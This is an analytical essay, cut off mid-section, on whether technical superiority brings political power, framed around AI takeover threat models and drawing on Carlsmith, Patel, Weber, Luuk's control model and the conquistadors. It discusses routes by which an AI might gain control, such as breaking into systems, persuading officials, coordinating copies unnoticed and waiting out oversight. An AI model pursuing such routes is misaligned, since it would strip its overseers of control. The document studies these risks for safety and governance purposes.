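# Does technical superiority bring social and political power?

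## What the question means and why it matters for AI

Technical superiority is a lead over others in science or engineering. Historians have long argued over how much such leads explain conquest and empire, and economists over how much of an invention's value goes to its inventor. AI safety is the field that studies how to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm. Its researchers took up the subject because some of their accounts of how humanity might lose control to AI assume that an actor with a large technical lead could use it to gain control of governments, firms and armies.

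AI already has a technical lead in parts of science. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, independent mathematicians announced that several proof-checkers had found all the steps valid (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). In September, OpenAI had released a solution to another famous problem about the Navier-Stokes equations of fluid flow. AI also writes most of the code at the leading AI companies.

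Yet no AI system commands an army, sits in a parliament or owns the computers it runs on. The nearest thing to an exception is Diella, an Albanian chatbot. Pérez (2026), in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*, reports that a state agency built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, that it later received ministerial rank and the job of fighting corruption, and that it has become embroiled in a scandal over public tenders. A human government gave Diella its rank and can take it away. It is much less clear how much political weight a lead in mathematics or programming would carry without such an appointment, and the answer depends heavily on what one means by power.

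### Skill, power and authority

Narrow technical superiority means being far better than others at science or engineering, without a matching lead in persuasion, leadership or politics. Some of the people most worried about AI have a broader superiority in mind. In *Isn't intelligence overrated?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares accept the objection that nerds do not run the world. But by intelligence they mean whatever separates humans from mice, which includes an orator's skill at moving a crowd as well as an engineer's skill at building a rocket. An AI with all of these abilities would have a political lead as well as a technical one. It is harder to say whether an AI, or a person, with only the technical abilities would gain political power.

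Power is the ability to get the outcomes one wants when others want something else. Writers on AI takeover often use the word more broadly. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, applies it to roughly anything that helps many kinds of agents pursue many kinds of goals, including money and computing equipment. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2025), points out that this is power-to, the capacity to do things, and distinguishes it from power-over, the capacity to make other people do what they otherwise would not. A researcher who cures cancer gains power-to, as do the patients who recover, and nobody has to lose for this to happen. But when power over someone is illegitimate, one party dominates the other.

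Bales uses the distinction to show what is wrong with this argument: AI systems will gain power, one party's power is another's loss, and therefore humans will lose power. The first claim is about power-to and the second is about power-over, so the conclusion does not follow. It is easy to make the same mistake about any technical lead. A lead brings power-to almost by definition, because it consists of being able to do what others cannot. Whether it also lets the holder prevail over people who object is an open empirical question.

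It is possible to prevail over others without giving orders. A landowner who dams a river prevails over the farmers downstream without telling them to do anything. Bales also allows that an AI could acquire enough land, energy and factories to leave people unable to run their own lives, even if it never commanded anyone.

Authority is the power people have when others accept their right to decide, for example because they hold an office or a legal mandate. Authority requires very little technical skill. Sotala (2018) observes in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* that whoever has authority over a nuclear power's arsenal could start a third world war with ordinary human intelligence.

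Influence over an institution also differs from control of it. An adviser has influence when the people in charge decide differently because of the advice. Someone controls an institution when its staff carry out that person's decisions even while disagreeing with them. The two can be hard to tell apart. Sotala imagines an AI that officially only advises a corporation, but whose advice has never been wrong, so no manager will risk their job by going against it. One test of whether such an AI has control is what would happen the first time it recommended something the board hated.

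Three invented cases show how technical superiority, social power and political power can differ. An engineer is the only person who understands the software that clears a bank's payments, so she can set her own salary and block any change to the software she dislikes. This is real power, but she cannot set the bank's lending policy, and her position weakens once a colleague learns the system. An inventor who has grown rich on a patent can influence a legislature by paying lobbyists, funding candidates and buying a newspaper, but the legislature can still tax the fortune or shorten the life of the patent. A president who cannot read a circuit diagram can have the inventor's product banned, because officials and police accept the order as binding. The president has the most power of the three and the least technical skill. Because the cases are invented, they show only that the definitions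 allow this, not how often it happens.

### Four routes from a technical lead to power

A technical lead can become power in four ways:

- By force, when the leader builds better weapons or breaks into opponents' computers, and so compels others to comply or leaves them unable to resist.
- By wealth, when the leader sells what it invents and uses the money to hire people, buy assets and reward cooperation.
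- By dependence, when others need something that only the leader can supply, and fear losing it.
- By authority, when a record of good results persuades others to give the leader the right to decide, through an appointment, a contract or a law.

Each route requires something besides the technical lead. Better weapons help an army less if it uses them badly, and military scholars use the term force employment for the doctrine and tactics by which an army uses what it has. Wealth depends on appropriability, the share of an innovation's benefits that the innovator keeps, and on complementary assets, the other things the innovator needs to profit, such as factories, a sales network or a regulator's approval. A supplier can exploit its customers' dependence only while they have no substitute and cannot seize the supply. Authority requires people to accept it, and they may refuse even when they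 do not doubt a party's competence.

One route can also lead to another. Money buys weapons, and a government that depends on a supplier may give it a formal role. Bales doubts that force would always be the best choice for an AI. War harms even the winner, and people under attack would fight back with whatever AI systems they still controlled, so buying human labour might be cheaper and safer than coercing it. Bales adds that trade can become a way to wield power, as critics say of the Bretton Woods institutions (the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank) and of China's Belt and Road lending. People would therefore take longer to notice an economic route to power than a military one, and would find it harder to classify.

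### Persons, firms, professions and states

A claim that technical skill brings power can be about a person, a firm, a profession or a state, and a finding at one of these levels may not hold at another.

The main reason is that inventions benefit people other than their inventors. If an invention is worth $100 million to a country and its inventor keeps 5 percent, the inventor gains $5 million and the rest of the country gains $95 million. If inventors typically kept nothing, they would be no richer than their neighbours, but countries with many inventors would still pull ahead of countries with few, provided that most of the benefit stayed inside the border. Studies could then correctly find that invention brings large gains to countries but none to individual inventors. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, but Patel (2026) notes in *The mistake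 of conflating intelligence and power* that Britain built an empire with the help of many people like him.

States also have armies, courts and state capacity (the ability to tax, administer, enforce law and carry out decisions), which persons and most firms lack. A state can give a better weapon to its existing army, while a company with the same weapon first has to raise an army inside the territory of a government that will oppose it. So evidence that technically advanced states beat less advanced ones does not show that a technically advanced firm could beat its own government.

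The inference also fails in the other direction. Physics has a lot to do with power, even though physicists rarely become presidents. Presidents decided what to do with the atomic bomb, but they had that choice only because physicists had built it.

It is unclear which level an AI belongs to, because a single model can run as thousands of copies that divide up work. This makes it resemble a skilled person in some ways and a large firm in others. Carlsmith acknowledges that the most powerful human actors have been groups with technology, such as countries and corporations, but answers that non-human agents can form groups too. The number of AI copies in a group does not by itself determine whether the group would have anything like a state's ability to raise revenue and command obedience.

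### Takeover and decisive strategic advantage

AI takeover means AI systems gaining control over humanity's future against human wishes. It differs from a coup in which people use AI to seize power for themselves. Bales distinguishes three kinds of loss humanity could suffer. In domination, AI systems exercise illegitimate power over people. In incapacitation, people can no longer build decent lives for themselves. In disenfranchisement, humans lose their say in where civilisation goes, though they might still live comfortably.

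A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for one actor to achieve complete world domination. Nick Bostrom introduced the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. His definition, as quoted by Sotala, refers to "technological and other advantages", without specifying how much of the lead must be technological. Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* proposes a stricter test. The actor must be able to stop all rivals from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop its own, and must plausibly be willing to do so. Pimpale includes willingness because a lead its holder would never use is hardly decisive. For example, senior American officers argued for a preventive war in the early Cold War, before the Soviet Union had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them. The plan never got past a strategy exercise, and President Eisenhower recoiled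 from the expected deaths.

Arguments that AI could take over the world need a step from technical ability to power, and that step tends to get little attention. Sotala reduces the standard argument to two claims. The first is that an artificial general intelligence, meaning an AI with roughly human breadth of ability, could become superintelligent. The second, which contains the step to power, is that superintelligence would enable it to take over the world. If "superintelligent" includes superhuman political skill, the second claim is fairly easy to believe. If it means superhuman science and engineering, proponents have to explain how laboratory results would lead people to obey the AI, or make their obedience unnecessary.

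Carlsmith's argument is longer and more careful. It holds that by 2070:

1. people will be able to build, at a feasible cost, AI systems that have advanced capabilities, make plans and understand what gaining power would do for them;
2. people will have strong incentives to build them;
3. systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that do seek it but still look attractive to deploy;
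4. some deployed systems will seek power in ways that do great damage, on the order of a trillion dollars;
5. this will grow into the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity;
6. that disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith put the probability of the whole chain of premises at about 5 percent in 2021 and raised it to more than 10 percent in May 2022. The step from skill to power is partly built into the first premise. Carlsmith defines an AI as having "advanced capability" if it outperforms the best humans at tasks that "grant significant power in today's world", such as scientific research, engineering, strategy, hacking and persuasion. An AI that excelled only at research would qualify only if excellent research grants significant power. Carlsmith admits that the standard is imprecise, and that the link between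 a given skill and real-world power can shift dramatically as society and technology change. Premise five requires that this power be enough to overcome human resistance.

Much of the philosophical criticism addresses another part of the argument. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, disputes that AI systems would want that much power. Money is useful for nearly any goal, yet most people who could use more of it would not rob a bank, because they also care about other people and the law. Whether a system that did want control could get it through technical skill is a separate question, so a reader can agree with Thorstad about motive and still worry about ability.

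A narrower set of skills might be enough to cause a catastrophe short of takeover. Sotala argues that an AI would need superhuman ability in only a few crucial domains, and names biological warfare, cyberwarfare and social manipulation, the first two of which are largely technical. Sotala therefore defines a lesser threshold, a major strategic advantage, as enough to threaten human society with a catastrophe of ten million deaths or more. An actor could reach that threshold without being able to govern even a town. Destroying things and getting people to do what one wants are different abilities, and evidence of one is weak evidence of the other.

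### Why the evidence is hard to read

People remember successes better than failures. Suppose 100 expeditions set out with better weapons than the people they attack, and 10 of them conquer a kingdom. If chroniclers record every conquest but only one failure in nine, a later historian will find 10 successes and 10 failures and estimate the odds of success at 50 percent instead of 10. Stories about technology founders have the same bias, because founders whose companies went bankrupt rarely get a biography. Selection can also make technical skill look less useful for gaining power than it is. Most scientists never seek high office, so their absence from it partly reflects what they wanted and is weaker evidence than it seems of what they could have achieved.

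The other general problem is confounding, because a technical lead usually comes with other advantages. Britain in the mid-nineteenth century had excellent steam engines, and it also had deep credit markets and the world's largest navy. Crediting its victories to the engines alone would ignore the part played by finance and naval strength. The cleanest test would compare two actors who differed only in technology, but such pairs are scarce because rich and well-organised societies pay for research, and research makes them richer.

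Even perfect records of the human past would not fully answer the question, since no past actor had an AI's combination of abilities and constraints. Carlsmith notes that neurons fire at most some hundreds of times a second, while computer processors run at around two billion cycles a second, and that people can copy or edit a program far more easily than a brain. But humans also choose how to build and train AI systems, and the victims of colonial powers never had that kind of control over their colonisers. The nearest precedent for a very wide gap in ability is the gap between species, and it is ambiguous. Human intelligence probably has a lot to do with why humans control the fate of chimpanzees. But Carlsmith observes that chimpanzees never controlled the fate of mice, despite being much more intelligent than them.

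*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) argues that leading theories of legitimate government assume rulers and the people they govern have roughly equal mental abilities. The philosopher John Rawls holds that citizens must be able to follow the reasons their rulers give them, and Philip Pettit that they must be able to recognise when a ruler interferes arbitrarily. People could do neither with an AI whose reasoning they could not check. They might refuse it authority for that reason, or they might defer to it because checking had become hopeless. The history of human experts and rulers is only a partial guide to which is more likely.

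## Theoretical arguments about intelligence, knowledge and control

Much of the disagreement about whether a smarter AI would be more powerful arises because people use the word "intelligence" in at least two senses. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who often interviews AI researchers, wrote a short, informal essay about this ambiguity in May 2026, which argues clearly against equating technical superiority with power.

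### Patel's argument

Patel argues roughly as follows:

1. If intelligence means the ability to achieve one's goals across many domains, then Donald Trump is the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin, and Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. On this definition, intelligence is just another name for power.
2. If intelligence means skill with abstract ideas, the most powerful people do not have the most of it. Patel suspects that extreme power correlates with it even less than with height.
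3. In the real world, power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work with you.
4. AI companies are making their systems smarter by training them on specific valuable tasks such as coding, and skill at such tasks does not correlate strongly with power.
5. So we should expect automated firms to outcompete everyone else in ordinary capitalist ways, rather than a single AI to outthink everyone else.

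Patel grants that an AI could seek power and that a digital mind could have Trump's skills and drives, but criticizes people for picturing a system that excels at science and then assuming it would excel at politics too. Patel blames this assumption partly on games like Go and Diplomacy, which reward strategic reasoning and leave out most of what makes people obey a government.

The first premise is too simple, because what people achieve depends on where they start as well as on how well they think. A president, for example, already commands an army and a treasury. A better definition would compare people who start with the same resources and face the same range of situations. Stalin might still score well, because he rose through a party full of able rivals, but he would get no credit for the Red Army. On this definition, intelligence helps people gain power but is distinct from it, and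 how much it helps is an empirical question.

Even on Patel's original definition, intelligence would correspond only to power-to, which *Automatic Authorities* (2024) describes as a resource that some people have more of than others. Someone with no power over anyone can still reach many goals that nobody opposes.

Patel's second premise is plausible, but it rests on a comparison among humans, whose mental abilities all fall within a fairly narrow range. The third describes how a president's power works, and has little to do with how that person became president. Winning authority takes skill in judging whom to trust, what to promise and when to betray an ally, and an AI might learn that skill. Authority is also only one of the four routes from a technical lead to power. For example, a hacker can shut down a power grid without having the engineers' trust.

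So the argument depends heavily on the fourth premise. Patel's examples of powerful non-scientists are relevant to AI systems if those systems stay much better at coding than at winning people over. But the examples have little bearing on AI if training on technical tasks also produces political skill, or leads to systems that have it.

### Patel's change of mind in November

Earlier in 2026, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. Six months after the essay, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 13, 2026), Patel expects AI systems to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within a couple of months. Soon afterwards, by 2030 and perhaps as early as 2027, Patel expects them to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field.

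The main reason for the change was progress in mathematics. AI systems were failing at high-school competition problems in 2024, and have since solved one of the seven famous Millennium Prize problems in 88 hours. Patel thinks AI research resembles the mathematics these systems do best, because researchers can measure whether a new training method works and a system can try many ideas from neighbouring fields. Patel also cites figures from AI companies, such as Anthropic's report that Claude led more than 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work as of August, up from under 1 percent in February.

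This limits how long the fourth premise might hold, but it doesn't affect the first three, which are about definitions and how human societies work. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), released eleven days later, Patel still calls GPT-6 a narrow intelligence that can solve Millennium Prize problems but cannot do a video editor's job. But Patel now thinks that narrow skill at AI research will produce general skill, because the systems will use it to build better successors. Patel imagines as much progress in one year as between GPT-3 and GPT-6, ending with systems as general as people. On this view, the stage in which AI has only a narrow technical lead might last a year or two.

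"Every field" presumably includes campaigning, negotiation and propaganda. An AI as good as the best human experts at these would no longer fit the description in the fourth premise. But it would still be like a very good campaign strategist, and most campaign strategists work for somebody else. If the November view is right, AI is much more likely to have the skills needed to gain authority, but people might still not grant it any.

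The AI researcher Paul Christiano is more pessimistic. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he estimates that if nothing slows the current trajectory, there is a 1 in 3 chance that a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. He also argues that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could have abilities that leave humans very little chance of competing with or controlling it. That contradicts the fourth premise, since such a system would never have run for office or managed a staff. Christiano leads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, so his judgment is informed, but it is still a forecast.

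### Capability, power and being indispensable

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor divide what people call intelligence into capability (what a system can do) and power (its ability to change its environment). A program capable of designing a bridge gains power when someone gives it a budget, a contractor and permission to build. People can therefore let capability grow while limiting power, by restricting what a system can access. Narayanan and Kapoor regard AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and they class it with electricity and the internet, which they also call normal despite their enormous effects.

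They also doubt that capability will advance rapidly in every domain. In slides for a World Bank conference that share the essay's title, Narayanan argues that most tasks are not like chess. He lists three kinds of limits to human ability. Chess players are limited by computation, so a machine that calculates more can beat them easily. Writing has intrinsic limits, and more calculation may not make a good essay much better. Medical researchers are limited by knowledge, because nobody yet knows how some diseases work.

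Mathematical proof is probably like chess in this respect, since a prover can settle the matter by thinking, without a laboratory. That would explain why AI has advanced so fast in mathematics, and why we can infer less than one might expect about other fields from its success there. Politics looks more like the other two. A negotiator often fails because the two sides want incompatible things, or because nobody knows what a third party will do, and faster calculation removes neither obstacle.

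Narayanan was still defending the view in October 2026, when the journalist Ezra Klein interviewed him for *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026). Its weak point is the assumption that people will keep limiting what AI systems are allowed to do. A company whose AI agent must ask permission before every purchase will be slower than a competitor whose agent can buy without asking. Capability and power are separate ideas, but they will still increase together if every company with a capable system gives it the company's passwords.

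One reason to expect people to give AI control is that they may come to depend on it. In *Economy and Society* (English translation 1968), the German sociologist Max Weber argued that a group does not gain power merely by being indispensable. Modern states cannot function without their officials, but Weber did not think this alone showed that officials were gaining power over everyone else. Factory workers were also indispensable to the economy, and some in the workers' movement expected this to bring them political power. Weber objected that, by this reasoning, slaves should have held power wherever they did the work and free men considered labour degrading.

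The slave example defeats the general claim that whoever does the necessary work ends up in charge. A slave-owning society could not do without slaves, but an owner could do without any particular slave, and could use violence to stop slaves from withholding their work together. This suggests that dependence gives power to suppliers who can refuse to supply and survive the response.

An AI model that runs half the country's offices could refuse to work more easily than a scattered workforce could, because its copies would not need to organize a strike in secret. But its owners can switch to a competitor's model or retrain the one they have, which is more than any employer can do to a striking worker. Such an AI's power would depend on how quickly its customers could replace it.

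Immediately after the passage on slaves, however, Weber writes that a fully developed bureaucracy normally has a great deal of power, and that its political master is in the position of a "dilettante facing the expert". Frederick the Great's angry decrees to abolish serfdom in Prussia came to nothing because his officials ignored them as the passing ideas of an amateur. Officials also protect their advantage by keeping what they know secret, and a poorly informed parliament suits them.

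So Weber argues that being needed does not bring power by itself, but that knowing things the ruler does not know, and controlling how orders are carried out, often does. This is a power to obstruct and steer more than to command. Frederick's officials could stop him from freeing the serfs, but that does not mean they could have made him start a war.

Weber describes how rulers defended themselves against expert officials. They set up councils of experts who kept one another in check, and a monarch could replace a difficult official with one of the many people waiting for promotion. Weber adds that a bureaucracy works for anyone who gains control of it. An occupying army only needs to replace the people at the top, and the offices keep running. Bismarck spent years making his ministers dependent on him, and when he resigned he was surprised that they carried on as if nothing much had happened.

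*The Digital Gorilla* (2026) compares AI systems to Weber's bureaucracies. Search engines select what people can easily find out, and credit-scoring models influence who is considered trustworthy. The paper argues that such systems in effect make decisions even where humans formally have the final say, because they determine which options the humans see. The comparison fits Frederick's problem well, but a credit-scoring model has no aims of its own, and its influence mostly serves the bank that uses it. An AI with its own aims would be closer to the Prussian officials.

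### Humans and chimpanzees

People who expect a superintelligent AI to become powerful often argue from the difference in intelligence between humans and chimpanzees, which is much wider than that between a physicist and a president. A chimpanzee is stronger than a person of the same weight, yet humans decide whether chimpanzees keep their forests. The obvious explanation is that humans are more intelligent.

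A serious reply to Patel's second premise is that when people differ only a little in some ability, other things decide who succeeds, even if the ability matters enormously. The best driver usually wins a race between cars with the same engine, but the driver hardly matters when a car races a bicycle. In the same way, luck, charm and ambition might decide which human becomes president, while a large enough gap in intelligence would outweigh all three. We would see a weak correlation among humans whether or not a large gap had this effect, so we cannot infer from it what would happen far outside the human range.

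Intelligence here has the broad meaning that Yudkowsky and Soares give it, which includes everything that makes decisions effective, even social skill. They would agree with Patel that a successful politician is good at something important, and would count that ability as intelligence.

The broad meaning of intelligence makes the argument more plausible but less relevant to narrow technical superiority. Humans defeated other apes through engineering, but also by hunting in groups, teaching their children, keeping promises to strangers and going along with leaders. The comparison cannot show which of these abilities gave them the advantage, because humans lead in all of them. AI's mathematical results are evidence of only one part of intelligence in the broad sense, so it would be a mistake to defend the link to power with the broad meaning and then cite those results as evidence that the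 dangerous kind of intelligence has arrived.

Timing is also a problem for the comparison between humans and chimpanzees. Our species is roughly 300,000 years old, and for most of that time small bands of humans had little effect on whether chimpanzees survived. The balance shifted as the number of people grew, along with the knowledge each generation inherited, from farming to firearms and chainsaws, and not because human brains suddenly improved. A lone human without that inheritance would have no obvious power over a troop of chimpanzees. The comparison therefore supports the claim that intelligent groups with a great deal of accumulated knowledge are powerful, which is weaker than the claim that intelligence alone is enough.

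People who accept the comparison can reasonably reply that an AI does not have to repeat those 300,000 years, because it starts with much of what humans have written down. If accumulating knowledge was the slow part, an AI could advance much faster than our ancestors did.

### Copies, speed and coordination

In response to Patel's remark that physicists do not run the world, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of his essay argues that an AI would not be like one physicist. A brilliant physicist may be hopeless at social matters, and Trump has authority but little sense of what physics and technology would let him do with it, so power among humans goes to whoever can direct people with different talents. The commenter argues that an AI with the right training could combine a great physicist's understanding with a politician's instincts, and run as thousands of copies working towards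 the same goal.

AI has several advantages over human experts. An AI can be an expert in many fields at once, which no human has time to become. Its owners can copy it as soon as they have another computer to run it on, whereas training another physicist takes over twenty years. It can also think faster than a person. Its copies could coordinate better than human colleagues, because they start out with the same knowledge and can pass on large amounts of information without misunderstandings. A thousand copies, each working ten times as fast as a person, would do 10,000 person-years of thinking every year.

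These differences make it misleading to treat an AI as an unusually clever individual. Patel's essay partly allows for them, since it expects automated firms rather than a lone genius. The forum commenter and Patel disagree mainly about how such a group would get its way and whether people could resist it.

Copying only multiplies the abilities a system already has. A thousand physicists probably have no better idea of how to campaign than one physicist who cannot win an election. The commenter's argument depends most on the AI gaining political instincts, which neither speed nor copying supplies. Copies also share blind spots, so they may all make the same mistake.

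The copies would also need a common purpose. Two copies of a model might work for rival companies, one drafting a lawsuit and the other the defence. They would set those tasks aside to cooperate only if their goals led them to, and having the same training does not guarantee that. If they did share a goal that conflicted with their users' wishes, they would still need a way to act on it without people noticing.

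Some political tasks do get easier for an actor that can do many things at once. A candidate can speak to perhaps a few hundred voters in a day, while an AI could hold a separate conversation with every voter in the country. That would be an enormous advantage if voters trusted what it told them.

Carlsmith, who takes the risk of takeover seriously, points out that a system can far outperform the best individual workers without outperforming the best human groups. Those groups would have the best available technology, including other AI systems that remain on their side. They would also have police, auditors and security teams who might be watching for a takeover attempt. The comparison with chimpanzees leaves out the help from other AI systems, since chimpanzees had no humans on their side. But Carlsmith also notes that a system which understands its situation is less likely to make attempts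 that would fail. A long period without attempts would therefore not be very reassuring.

### Luuk's model of intelligence, knowledge and control

Thinking faster helps less when the thinker has to wait for something. In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026), Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at Pfizer and the University of Tartu, tries to work out how much less. The paper gives the most explicit version of the view that intelligence is only one ingredient of power, and its assumptions are easy to find.

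Luuk first defines three quantities. Control is the set of actions that an agent can carry out, given its permissions, tools and physical access. Knowledge is what the agent can look up without running experiments or breaking in anywhere. Intelligence is how well it picks true hypotheses, compared with another agent that has the same knowledge and computing budget. Luuk illustrates the difference between knowledge and intelligence with Archimedes, who was probably as gifted as Einstein but could not have discovered relativity, because he lacked algebraic notation, calculus and the experiments that prompted the theory.

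Luuk models an agent's ability to affect the world as IKC + KC + C, where I is intelligence, K is knowledge and C is control, each on a scale from 0 to 1. An agent with no control therefore scores 0, however intelligent it is. The first term stands for new discoveries, the second for following known procedures and the third for what an agent can do with control alone. For example, a dictator who understands nothing about economics can still ruin an economy.

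Suppose that K and C are both 0.1. Raising I from 0 to 1 then lifts the total from 0.11 to 0.12, while raising C from 0.1 to 1, with I at 0, lifts it from 0.11 to 1.1. Control has the larger effect here because of the formula's structure. K and C are never above 1, so an increase in I raises the total by at most the size of the increase, while an increase in C raises it by at least the size of the increase. Luuk presents the formula as a simple scheme that meets certain starting assumptions, so the comparison doesn't show which ingredient matters most.

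The second part of the paper is about how much faster a more intelligent agent makes discoveries. Imagine a researcher with a large pile of ideas, some of which would lead to progress if tested. At each step the researcher either recognises the best idea in the pile or picks one at random, and then tests it. Luuk compares two such agents with this formula, written here with slightly simpler symbols:

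M = (b1 + (1 − b1)r) / (b2 + (1 − b2)r)

The symbols mean the following:

- b1 is the more intelligent agent's probability of recognising the best idea at each step.
- b2 is the same probability for the less intelligent agent.
- r is the fraction of ideas in the pile that would lead to progress, and so also the chance that a random pick succeeds.
- M is the speed-up, meaning how many times longer the less intelligent agent waits, on average, for its next success.

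The top of the fraction is the first agent's chance of success per test. With probability b1 it recognises a good idea, and with probability 1 − b1 it guesses and succeeds a fraction r of the time. The bottom is the same for the second agent. With b1 = 0.9 and b2 = 0.1, the results are:

| Fraction of good ideas (r) | First agent's chance per test | Second agent's chance per test | Speed-up (M) |
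|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.55 | about 1.7 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.19 | about 4.8 |
| close to 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | about 9 |

Better judgment saves little time when half the ideas are good, because even a poor judge soon finds one. It saves much more when almost all of them are bad, although the speed-up never exceeds b1/b2, which is 9 here. Intelligence therefore gives the largest relative advantage in the hardest searches. But if each test takes a month, the first agent still needs a little over a month per success, no matter how quickly it thinks.

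Luuk then ran computer simulations in which agents searched an artificial landscape of 100 possible discoveries, some of which required earlier ones. The simulations covered six scenarios and five levels of intelligence, with 100 runs for each combination. Raising intelligence from 0.1 to 0.9 sped up discovery by a factor of 1.8 to 8.9, within the ceiling of 9. This was a modest test of the algebra, because the formula assumes a fixed set of ideas, whereas the simulated set changed as the agents learned.

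Other results follow almost directly from the set-up. Luuk set each test to take 100 units of time in the physical scenario and 1 unit in the digital one, and intelligence could not change either number. Even a perfect judge of ideas needed 902 units to finish in the physical scenario, against 9.4 in the digital one. Because the simulation assumes that experiments impose a minimum time on progress, it can show how long that minimum would be but not that it exists.

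This assumption matters a great deal, because a clever scientist may find a quicker way to test ideas as well as choose among them. If the first agent could replace a month-long experiment with one that takes a day, its advantage in the hardest case would rise from 9 to about 270. An agent with enough laboratories would also gain by running many tests at once. Luuk acknowledges that the model leaves out knowledge gained by reasoning alone and the reuse of earlier results in new combinations.

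The advantage is bounded, but the ceiling could be any size because it also depends on numbers that nobody has measured. It is 9 because Luuk assigned 0.1 to an ordinary agent and 0.9 to a superintelligent one. With 0.009 for the ordinary agent, the ceiling is 100, and the simulated speed-up reached 55.

The simulations also include approval steps, where an agent must wait for authorisation to continue. In the digital scenario, adding ten of these cut the speed-up from 8.6 to 2.8. For example, if one agent needs 10 days and another 90, the first is nine times as fast. If both must also wait 20 days for signatures, they take 30 and 110 days, and the first is less than four times as fast. The approvals further reduce the more intelligent agent's relative advantage, but it still finishes first. The result also depends on the agent being unable to forge a signature or persuade an official to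 sign early.

Luuk accepts that the argument is weakest for purely digital goals, where an AI can run tests in seconds and may not need independent approval. The argument is stronger when a plan needs new physical technology. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 but did not detect it until 2012, and a theorem gives nobody control over anything physical until someone uses it to build something. On this view, AI's recent successes in mathematics come from the field where waiting matters least.

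The largest question for the model is whether intelligence can be used to gain control. Luuk's definitions count a successful break-in as an increase in control, so if an AI outwitted a security team and took over its computers, the model would count the gain under C, even though intelligence had made it possible. Persuading an official to hand over a password raises the same problem. Patel's account of authority has a similar gap, since it describes what a president can do once in office but not what sort of mind could reach office.

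Luuk replies that good security does not depend on a single person. If a dangerous action requires approval from several people through separate channels, an AI gains little by fooling one of them. Luuk concedes that limiting control would be futile if every complex system had a flaw that exposed its most important functions and a superintelligence were sure to find it. But the AI would have to find the flaw, get the access needed to exploit it and act before the defenders responded. Whether it could do so depends on how people designed that particular system. Commercial pressure works against the defenders, because customers want AI agents that can do many things, and approval steps slow the agents down.

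## Histories of conquest by small, better-equipped forces

Luuk's model leaves open how an agent that starts with very little control could gain more. Some groups of people have managed this. In the early sixteenth century, a few hundred Spaniards with steel, horses and guns landed on the edges of two large American empires, and Spain went on to rule both. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts, AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) argues that an AI might do something similar.

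### Kokotajlo's argument

Kokotajlo was answering people who thought an AI would need godlike technology to take over. On their view, an AI that starts in one laboratory with little money would have to become stronger than the rest of the world combined. He offers three commanders as counterexamples, with these dates and numbers:

| Commander | Years | European force | Opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
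| Hernán Cortés | 1519–1521 | about 500 men at the landing, about 1,000 at the final siege | the Aztec Empire, with several million people |
| Francisco Pizarro | from 1532, with full Spanish control by 1572 | 168 men | the Inca Empire, which was much bigger |
| Afonso de Albuquerque | 1506–1513 | usually about 1,000 men | port cities around the Indian Ocean |

Kokotajlo concludes that a small force can occasionally conquer a large region quickly, even if it has a tiny share of the world's resources, knows little about the region and is internally divided. Cortés was disobeying orders and had to defeat a Spanish army that came to arrest him, and Pizarro's men fought a civil war against each other before they had finished conquering Peru.

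Kokotajlo thinks better technology was necessary but not enough. If Cortés had given all his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them to use it and gone home, he doubts that they would have conquered Mexico. He guesses that they would have lacked the Europeans' skill in strategy and diplomacy, which came from experience. The Portuguese had been seizing ports and building forts around Africa for over a century, and Pizarro could copy Cortés. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo describes military takeover as a diplomatic process, in which each victory brings allies for the next battle. He suggests that we should imagine humans with AI advisers fighting humans without them, rather than humans fighting robots, though the advisers might end up as the real rulers.

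If this is right, the conquistadors had a political lead as well as a technical one, so their success is weak evidence of what the technical lead would have achieved alone. Kokotajlo's description of the technical lead as modest is also disputable, because armies in Europe and Asia had used iron weapons and cavalry for more than two thousand years, and Mexico had neither.

### The conquest of Mexico

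Cortés landed on the coast of Tabasco in spring 1519, where his horsemen and cannons helped him beat a much larger Maya army. According to HistoryNet, most of that army were conscripted commoners, so Cortés overestimated his own strength. The Maya then gave him several enslaved women. One of them, Malintzin, spoke both Maya and Nahuatl, the Aztecs' language, and became his interpreter. Further north, before disease had played any part, he found his first allies, the Totonacs, who resented paying tribute to the Aztecs.

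In September 1519, the Spaniards fought Tlaxcala, an independent state at war with the Aztecs. In the first clash, a small party of Tlaxcalan soldiers killed two horses and wounded three others and two men. Larger battles followed. Steel weapons and tight formations kept the Spaniards alive, but they were far from the coast and could not replace their losses. Although Tlaxcala had not been defeated, its leaders then decided to form an alliance with the Spaniards, whose weapons made them useful allies.

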